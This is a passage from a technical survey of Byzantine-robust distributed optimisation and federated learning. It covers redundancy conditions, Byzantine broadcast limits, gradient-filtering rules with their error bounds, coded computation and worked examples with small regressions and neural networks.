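The guarantee does not protect the honest agents it leaves out. Suppose four honest people who live at positions 0, 0, 0 and 10 on a street want a place to meet, and a Byzantine agent claims to live at 0. If each person's cost is their squared distance from the meeting place, the server picks 0, because it fits four of the five reported homes perfectly. The guarantee holds because the three honest people at 0 have a total cost of 0, but the honest person at 10 has a cost of 100. The best meeting place for all four is 2.5, where their total cost is 75. In learning, the ignored agent could be the only hospital with data on a rare disease.

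The guarantee also depends on constants added to the agents' costs. Adding 1,000 to one honest agent's cost raises the limit by 1,000 without changing any minimiser. Gupta and Vaidya therefore subtract each reported function's own minimum before running the algorithm. If the agents have 2f-redundancy, the lowest honest total is then zero, so at least N - 2f honest agents must have zero cost at the server's answer, which makes the answer exact. This method needs one minimisation for each group of N - f agents and no comparison with smaller groups.

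Earlier work by Su and Vaidya involved a similar loss. Their algorithms for a single parameter minimise a weighted sum of the honest agents' cost functions. With H honest agents, no algorithm can guarantee that more than H - f of the weights are bounded away from zero, so up to f honest agents may have almost no influence.

### Replacing the server

If there is no trusted server, each agent can send its cost function to all the others by Byzantine broadcast, a protocol that gives every honest agent the same version of each message even if the sender is Byzantine. Every honest agent then runs the server's algorithm on the same inputs and reaches the same answer. Gupta and Vaidya note that this works if every agent has a link to every other and f < N/3.

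An example with three agents shows why the limit is a third. Suppose agent A tells B "0" and tells C "1". C then tells B that A sent "1". B can't tell whether A sent different messages or C is lying about what A sent.

Digital signatures remove this limit, because C can show the message that A signed. Broadcast without signatures is possible exactly when N > 3f, but with signatures it can tolerate any number of faulty agents. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) attributes both results to Lamport, Shostak and Pease, and *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) describes the same difference. With signatures, the agents can therefore imitate the server whenever f < N/2, a limit that also applies to the server.

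The one-third limit comes from the broadcast method, not from redundancy. According to *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy*, agents with 2f-redundancy can find the intersection of their sets of minimisers without signatures if N ≥ 2f + 2 and the remaining agents can still communicate after any 2f are removed. Each agent keeps a point from its own set unless more than f others report that the point is not in theirs. A correct point is kept because at most f Byzantine agents can falsely object to it. At least 2f + 1 agents should object to a wrong point, and at least f + 1 of them are honest, which is enough to remove it. The result is the same even if a Byzantine agent sends different reports to different agents.

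The six-agent regression fits this case with f = 2. Any two rows determine the parameters, so every wrong point conflicts with the data of at least five agents. If all six agents are linked to one another, each honest agent finds the right parameters despite two Byzantine agents, although general broadcast without signatures would require seven agents. With only 2f + 1 agents, redundancy lets each agent solve the problem alone, without communicating.

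Exchanging whole cost functions or sets of minimisers is rarely practical. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, exchange only current estimates of w, again in a network where every agent has a link to every other. Each agent ignores the f estimates farthest from its own, moves towards the others, and then goes to the nearest minimiser of its own cost. With 2f-redundancy and a small enough step size, the honest estimates converge exponentially fast to the right answer if

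f/(N - f) < (1 - √(1 + λ/μ))².

μ limits how quickly each honest agent's gradient can change, and λ is the minimum curvature of the average honest cost. Redundancy ensures that λ is at most μ, so the right-hand side is at most about 0.17. Even in the best case, the guarantee holds only when fewer than 15 per cent of agents are Byzantine, and tolerating one requires at least seven agents in total. An exhaustive server could tolerate one Byzantine agent among three if all three had the same cost function.

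## Training by gradients when some agents are Byzantine

A server that searches exhaustively solves one minimisation for every group of N - f agents. With 50 agents and f = 4, there are 230,300 such groups, and the server compares each one with 163,185 subgroups. For a neural network, each minimisation is a full training run.

In practice, agents train a shared model by sending gradients to a server. The gradient of an agent's cost lists how fast the cost rises with each of the d parameters. In every round, the server sends the current parameter vector w to the agents, each agent returns its gradient at w, and the server moves w a small step against the average gradient. Each agent sends only d numbers per round and doesn't share its data. But a single Byzantine agent can send a gradient large enough to outweigh all the others, so the server needs to use a gradient filter instead of the average.

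The drawback is that the server receives only the gradients at one point. The number of Byzantine agents it can withstand therefore depends on how steep the agents' cost functions are, as well as on which agents can determine the parameters.

### Discarding the longest gradients

Gupta and Vaidya proposed a filter in 2019 that ranks gradients by length. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends w to every agent and collects N gradients.
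2. It sorts the gradients by length and discards the f longest.
3. It adds up the other N - f, multiplies the sum by a step size and subtracts the result from w.
4. If w has left a large region fixed in advance, the server moves it back to the nearest point in the region.

The filtering takes time proportional to N(d + log N), little more than reading the messages.

The filter may discard gradients from honest agents and keep false ones. It can still work because, under 2f-redundancy, every honest gradient is zero at the right answer w*. If a false gradient survives, the f discarded gradients include at least one honest gradient that is at least as long as the false one. Honest gradients shrink as w approaches w*, so the attacker's influence shrinks too.

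Two numbers determine whether w approaches w* at all. Let r be the distance between them. The largest curvature of any honest agent's cost, μ, limits the length of an honest gradient to μr. The smallest curvature of the average cost of any N - 2f honest agents, γ, ensures that their average gradient pulls w towards w* with a strength of at least γr. At least N - 2f of the gradients that the server keeps are honest, so together they pull with at least (N - 2f)γr. The other f can push the wrong way with at most fμr. The honest pull is stronger if

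(N - 2f)γ > fμ, which is the same as f/N < 1/(2 + μ/γ).

With suitable step sizes, w then converges to w*. The same condition is enough when some agents are slow and the server reuses their last gradients, provided the delays are bounded.

In linear regression, (N - 2f)γ equals σ², where σ is the margin of the agents' data for a budget of f. The rank condition requires only σ² > 0, while this filter's condition requires σ² > fμ.

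Near the limit, the guaranteed progress is very slow. For N = 50, f = 4 and μ/γ = 8, Gupta and Vaidya's formula guarantees that the error falls by about 0.04 per cent per round, so halving it could take 1,900 rounds. With no Byzantine agents and the same curvature ratio, halving it could take 88 rounds.

### Four Byzantine agents or twenty-four

If every pair of the 50 agents holds enough data to determine the parameters, the rank condition allows 24 Byzantine agents. The table shows how many the filter's condition allows. The table also includes a variant that shortens the f longest gradients to the length of the next longest instead of discarding them. Gupta and Vaidya state the variant's condition, f/N < 1/(2 + μ/γ - γ/μ), without proof.

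| μ/γ | Discarding the longest | Shortening the longest | Rank condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 24 |

The table holds μ/γ fixed, which makes the filters look better than they are. As f grows, the groups of N - 2f agents shrink, so γ never rises and usually falls.

Even when all the honest costs are identical, discarding the gradients with the largest norms works only if fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine. Suppose one of three agents is Byzantine, the other two have the cost (w - 5)²/2, and the server starts at w = 0. The honest agents both send the gradient -5. If the Byzantine agent sends 4.999, the server discards one honest gradient and adds the other two gradients to get -0.001, so its estimate barely moves. A majority vote on the agents' own minimisers would give the correct answer,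 w = 5, at once.

The convex decoder for sensors can correct fewer attacks than the exhaustive search for a similar reason: its null-space condition also depends on how strongly the sensors respond. In the earlier example of an object at rest in a plane, with eight sensors pointing in evenly spaced directions, the exhaustive search corrects three attacks and the convex decoder two. If eight agents hold the same eight rows as regression data, the curvature condition holds for only one Byzantine agent. For f = 1, the ratio μ/γ is 2.9 and the limit on f/N is 0.20, above the required 0.125. For f = 2, the ratio is 5.8 and the limit falls to 0.13, below the required 0.25.

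The comparison can make the filter look weaker than it is. The null-space condition is exact, so the convex decoder can fail whenever it doesn't hold. The curvature condition is only sufficient, and it assumes that the steepest honest cost and the weakest honest group matter at the same moment.

Noise widens the gap. Under (2f,ε)-redundancy, the exhaustive server's error is at most 2ε. Liu and colleagues prove that discarding the longest gradients leaves an error of at most

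4(μ/γ)fε/α, where α = 1 - (f/N)(1 + 2μ/γ),

as long as α is positive. Here γ is the smallest curvature over groups of N - f agents. With N = 50 and μ/γ = 8, this covers at most two Byzantine agents, and for two the bound is 200ε.

### Trimming each parameter, and a test with six agents

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean is another common filter. For each parameter, the server sorts the N numbers the agents sent, discards the f highest and f lowest, and averages the other N - 2f. The result always lies between the lowest and highest honest values for that parameter.

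Liu and colleagues compared the two filters on a regression with six agents, two parameters and f = 1. The true parameters are (1,1), and each response includes noise. Agent 1 is Byzantine and sends its gradient with the sign reversed. The table shows the data and the gradients the server receives if it starts at w = (0,0) and the cost is half the squared error.

| Agent | Data row | Response | Gradient received | Length |
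|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Byzantine) | (1, 0) | 0.9108 | (0.91, 0) | 0.91 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.5) | 1.3349 | (-1.07, -0.67) | 1.26 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.8) | 1.3376 | (-0.67, -1.07) | 1.26 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1.0033 | (0, -1.00) | 1.00 |
| 5 | (-0.5, 0.8) | 0.2142 | (0.11, -0.17) | 0.20 |
| 6 | (-0.8, 0.5) | -0.3615 | (-0.29, 0.18) | 0.34 |

Discarding the longest gradient removes the one from agent 3, which is honest and whose gradient is only slightly longer than agent 2's. The remaining five gradients, including the false one, add up to (-0.34, -1.66). The trimmed mean discards -1.07 and 0.91 for the first parameter and -1.07 and 0.18 for the second, giving (-0.21, -0.46). The honest average is (-0.38, -0.55). Since the server moves against the gradient, both filters raise both parameters, as the honest average would.

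The best fit to the five honest agents is (1.0780, 0.9825), and ε is 0.0890. After 500 rounds, the distances from the best fit were:

| Attack by agent 1 | Discarding the longest | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient | 0.0239 | 0.0167 |
| Random numbers with a standard deviation of 200 | 0.00005 | 0.0015 |

The crude random attack did almost no harm because the filter rarely keeps gradients that long. All four errors are below ε, less than half the 2ε bound guaranteed for the exhaustive server.

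For these data α is -0.10, so the bound of Liu and colleagues doesn't apply. A theorem by Gupta and Vaidya for noisy gradients does apply, but it only guarantees that the estimate ends up within about 9.8 of (1,1). In all four runs it ended within 0.08. The two simple attacks don't show how much further a cleverer attacker could push the estimate. Gupta and Vaidya tried a stronger attack on the same data rows without noise. Their Byzantine agent knew the answer and sent a gradient that pushed the server's estimate directly away from it, just short enough for the server to keep. The estimate still converged. The curvature condition holds narrowly in that case, with f/N at 0.167 and the limit at 0.170.

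The theorem for the trimmed mean is more restrictive. Liu and colleagues require that any two honest gradients differ by at most λ times the length of the longer one, with λ < γ/(μ√d). Since γ is at most μ, λ must be below 1, so wherever one honest gradient is zero, all the others must be zero too. Every honest agent could therefore find the answer alone, which none of the six can do with a single data point. The bound on λ also tightens as the number of parameters d grows. With 431,080 parameters, λ would have to be below 0.0015 even if γ equaled μ.

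More recent filters avoid this dependence on dimension with a moderate amount of computation. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one that has strong bounds on the error an attacker can introduce and runs in almost linear time. In its experiments, the filter neutralised many known attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

### When honest gradients disagree

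Agents with different data usually have no common minimiser, so their gradients differ even at the best compromise. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the disagreement with the numbers G and B from the previous section. At every w, the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean must be at most

G² + B² × (length of the mean honest gradient)².

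Earlier theory used G alone, which excludes even simple regressions. Suppose one honest agent's gradient is w and another's is always 0. Each gradient's squared distance from the mean is w²/4, which grows without limit as w grows, so no value of G is large enough. But the mean gradient is w/2, so B = 1 and G = 0 describe the pair exactly.

Let λ now be the curvature of the average honest cost. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for f/N below the limit of 1/(2 + B²) given earlier, no algorithm can guarantee an average honest cost closer to its minimum than

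(1/8λ) × fG²/(N - (2 + B²)f).

They call the limit the breakdown point. With N = 50 and B = 1, raising f from 4 to 16 makes this minimum error 76 times as large, and at f = 17 there is no guarantee.

The proof uses two explanations of the same reports, as the proofs for sensors do. Suppose there are five agents and f = 1. Agent 1 reports the cost (w - 10)²/2, agent 5 reports w²/2, and agents 2, 3 and 4 each report kw²/2 for some small k. If agent 1 is Byzantine, the honest agents' total cost is lowest at w = 0. If agent 5 is Byzantine, it is lowest at w = 10/(1 + 3k), which is 7.7 for k = 0.1 and 9.7 for k = 0.01. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are honest in both cases and their costs are lowest at 0, but those costs are so flat that they hardly affect the result. These agents correspond to a group of sensors with full rank and a tiny margin. In the general proof, B limits how flat the corresponding costs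 can be, and G limits how far apart the two minimizers can be.

Under 2f-redundancy, all the honest gradients are zero at the common answer, so a positive G at that point would mean that redundancy is missing. If G = 0 and the N - f honest agents have convex costs, they also have the required redundancy whenever f/N is below the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²). To see why, suppose some w minimises the costs of N - 2f honest agents but not the honest total. Only the remaining f honest agents then have nonzero gradients, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average squared length of the honest gradients is at least (N - f)/f times the squared length of their mean. The definition of B allows a factor of at most 1 + B². So (N - f)/f ≤ 1 + B², which means that f/N is at least 1/(2 + B²), and no such w can exist below the breakdown point.

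For example, suppose four agents are honest, one is Byzantine, and only one honest agent has any data about a parameter. Then B² = 3 and the breakdown point is one fifth, which equals the fraction of Byzantine agents. The server can't tell the informed agent from a Byzantine one.

Allouah and colleagues also show that B² never needs to exceed 2μ/λ - 1. Substituting this value turns 1/(2 + B²) into 1/(1 + 2μ/λ), the limit Gupta and Vaidya found in 2019 for their filter when γ is unknown. But this value is only an upper bound on B², and agents with similar data may disagree much less. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* instead bounds B² using the similarity between the Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) of the honest agents' costs.

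By 2026 the upper and lower bounds on the error matched for a broad class of methods. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a lower bound by constructing two problems with different minima for which a robust filter gives the same output. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, allow for both G and B, and for gradients that agents estimate from random samples of their data. They rate a filter by a number κ: the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared spread of the honest gradients. No filter can have a κ below f/(N - 2f). Ruan and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the honest cost settles at a level proportional to

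κ(G² + σ²)/(1 - κB²),

where σ² is the variance of the sampling noise (not the margin), and that training with such filters can't avoid this error in general. For the best possible κ, the factor κ/(1 - κB²) equals f/(N - (2 + B²)f), the same factor as in the 2023 bound.

Local momentum removes the σ² term. Each honest agent sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one, for instance nine tenths of the previous average plus one tenth of the new gradient. If the noise is independent from round to round, these weights cut its variance by a factor of about 19. The honest messages then lie closer together, so a false one must be closer to them to go undetected. Momentum doesn't reduce G, because differences between the agents' data don't average out over time.

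These bounds use one G and one B for the whole training run. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) instead studies how the disagreement changes from round to round in regression. A server with a small clean data set can avoid some of the difficulty by scoring each gradient against that set, much as a protected sensor rules out false states. Ruan and colleagues note that such a data set is often unavailable.

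### Redundancy by design

If the server controls which agents process which data, it can apply the repetition code described earlier to gradients. DRACO, which Chen, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, assigns every batch of data to 2f + 1 agents and takes a majority vote on its gradient. Curvature then doesn't matter, but f = 4 requires nine times as much computation. For N = 50 and f = 24, each batch would go to 49 of the 50 agents. Honest agents must also return identical gradients for the same batch, so they need the same random choices and rounding.

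For linear models, Data, Song and Diggavi developed a code in 2018 that requires less computation. The gradients of these models come from multiplying the data matrix by a vector, and a worker can multiply a weighted sum of data blocks instead of a single block. Suppose the server needs the products a and b from two blocks of data, and one worker may be Byzantine. Four workers can compute a, b, a + b and a + 2b. Any two of these determine both products, so the results for two different pairs (a, b) differ in at least three of the four positions, and the server can correct one false result. This takes four multiplications, compared with six for three copies of each block.

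Such a code can work with N/(N - 2f) times the original computation, which is about 1.2 times for N = 50 and f = 4, and at most three times if no more than a third of the workers are Byzantine. Candes and Tao studied the same decoding problem.

The gradient of a neural network isn't linear in its data, so a worker can't get a useful result from a weighted sum of images. It has to compute the separate gradients before combining them, which returns the factor to 2f + 1. Codes also require the server to decide which data each agent holds. Liu and colleagues contrast this with redundancy already present in the agents' cost functions, which a filter can use without extra work.

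### Without a server

Agents that can use Byzantine broadcast can run a gradient filter themselves, because all the honest agents receive the same N gradients. If 50 agents train a model with 431,080 parameters this way, they exchange about a billion numbers per round, not counting the repeated messages that broadcast requires. With a server, the total is 43 million.

The method of Gupta and colleagues described earlier needs no Byzantine broadcast, since the agents exchange estimates instead of gradients. But each agent must compute its own exact minimiser, which is easy for a small regression and impractical for a neural network. Su and Shahrampour's peer-to-peer method for linear estimation uses trimmed means. According to Gupta and Vaidya, its proof holds only if a certain measure of the data stays below 1. In the noiseless six-agent regression, the measure reaches 1.015 when agent 6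 is Byzantine, so the proof doesn't cover even that example.

### What changes in a deep network

A deep network's training cost has many minimisers. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives different parameters but the same predictions. Gradient methods handle this better than methods that compare minimisers, because all the agents evaluate their gradients at the same w. But the theorems for such costs guarantee only a point where the average honest gradient is small, and many different models can meet this condition. An attacker may be able to influence which one the server reaches.

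2f-redundancy isn't ensured even if a large network can fit every honest agent's data perfectly, so that all the honest costs have a common minimiser. The network may also fit the data of N - 2f agents with parameters that fail on the other agents' data, and the data of those N - 2f agents alone can't rule these parameters out.

Deep networks don't meet the curvature condition either. It requires a positive γ everywhere w may go, but a deep network's cost curves downwards in some directions, so γ is zero or negative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume a positive γ, but say that many learning problems have one near a local minimum. That may be true at the end of training but not at the beginning. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) replaces the fixed upper limit on curvature, μ, with one that grows with the gradient, which suits neural networks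 better. Its method scales each update to a fixed length, so a steep region can't cause a very large step.

Sampling noise may be the most serious of these problems in practice. Agents estimate gradients from small random batches, and the noise can be much longer than the true gradient. Suppose 50 agents train with f = 4, the true gradient has length 1 for every agent, and the noise has length 10. Each Byzantine agent sends the true gradient multiplied by −10. These false gradients are slightly shorter than a typical honest one, so the filter keeps them. The 42 remaining honest gradients add about 42 in the right direction and the four false ones subtract 40, so training almost stops. With f = 5, the server would move backwards on average. Batches 100 times as large would reduce the noise to length 1 and make false gradients of this size easy to filter out.

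Smaller false reports also add up. If four of 50 agents shift one parameter's gradient by one standard deviation of the honest noise, always in the same direction, the average moves by 0.08 standard deviations per round. No single report looks unusual. Over 1,000 rounds with a constant step size, the shifts total 80 standard deviations, while the random errors of the 46 honest agents partly cancel and reach about five. Momentum helps because it narrows the range within which such a shift looks normal.

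An agent that can send any gradient is more dangerous than one that computes gradients correctly from false data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that Byzantine failures can harm a model's performance on new data more than data poisoning does. A test in which the agents only relabel their images may therefore understate the risk.

Early experiments with neural networks were encouraging but didn't test the worst case. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained LeNet, an image classifier with 431,080 parameters, on three sets of 60,000 small images with 20 agents, three of them Byzantine. The Byzantine agents reversed their gradients or swapped their labels. When the longest gradients were discarded, accuracy came close to that of training without an attack, though a gap remained. Each agent held images from only two of the ten classes, and four agents shared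 each class. Removing 2f = 6 agents can therefore eliminate a class, so these data can't have the redundancy that exact recovery requires. If all three Byzantine agents had held the same class, only one honest agent would have been left to represent it.

Experiments in 2026 cover a wider range of models. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), up to 20 per cent of the machines are Byzantine, and in one attack they send the true gradient multiplied by -5. Trimmed means and medians perform about equally well. The error stays bounded but settles at a higher level than without an attack. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* trains a GPT-style language model with about 400,000 parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Each of the 20 workers, three of them Byzantine, has a different stretch of text. All the methods reduce perplexity,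 roughly the number of characters the model is choosing between, from over 60 to between 10 and 12. The paper's own method is best or close to best in most settings.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) uses much larger models. Its agents fine-tune pretrained networks, including a version of Llama-3.2 with about 1.2 billion parameters, to sort news stories into four topics and questions into ten. The experiment therefore tests how well a filter protects fine-tuning, but not the long initial training, when small biases have the most time to accumulate.
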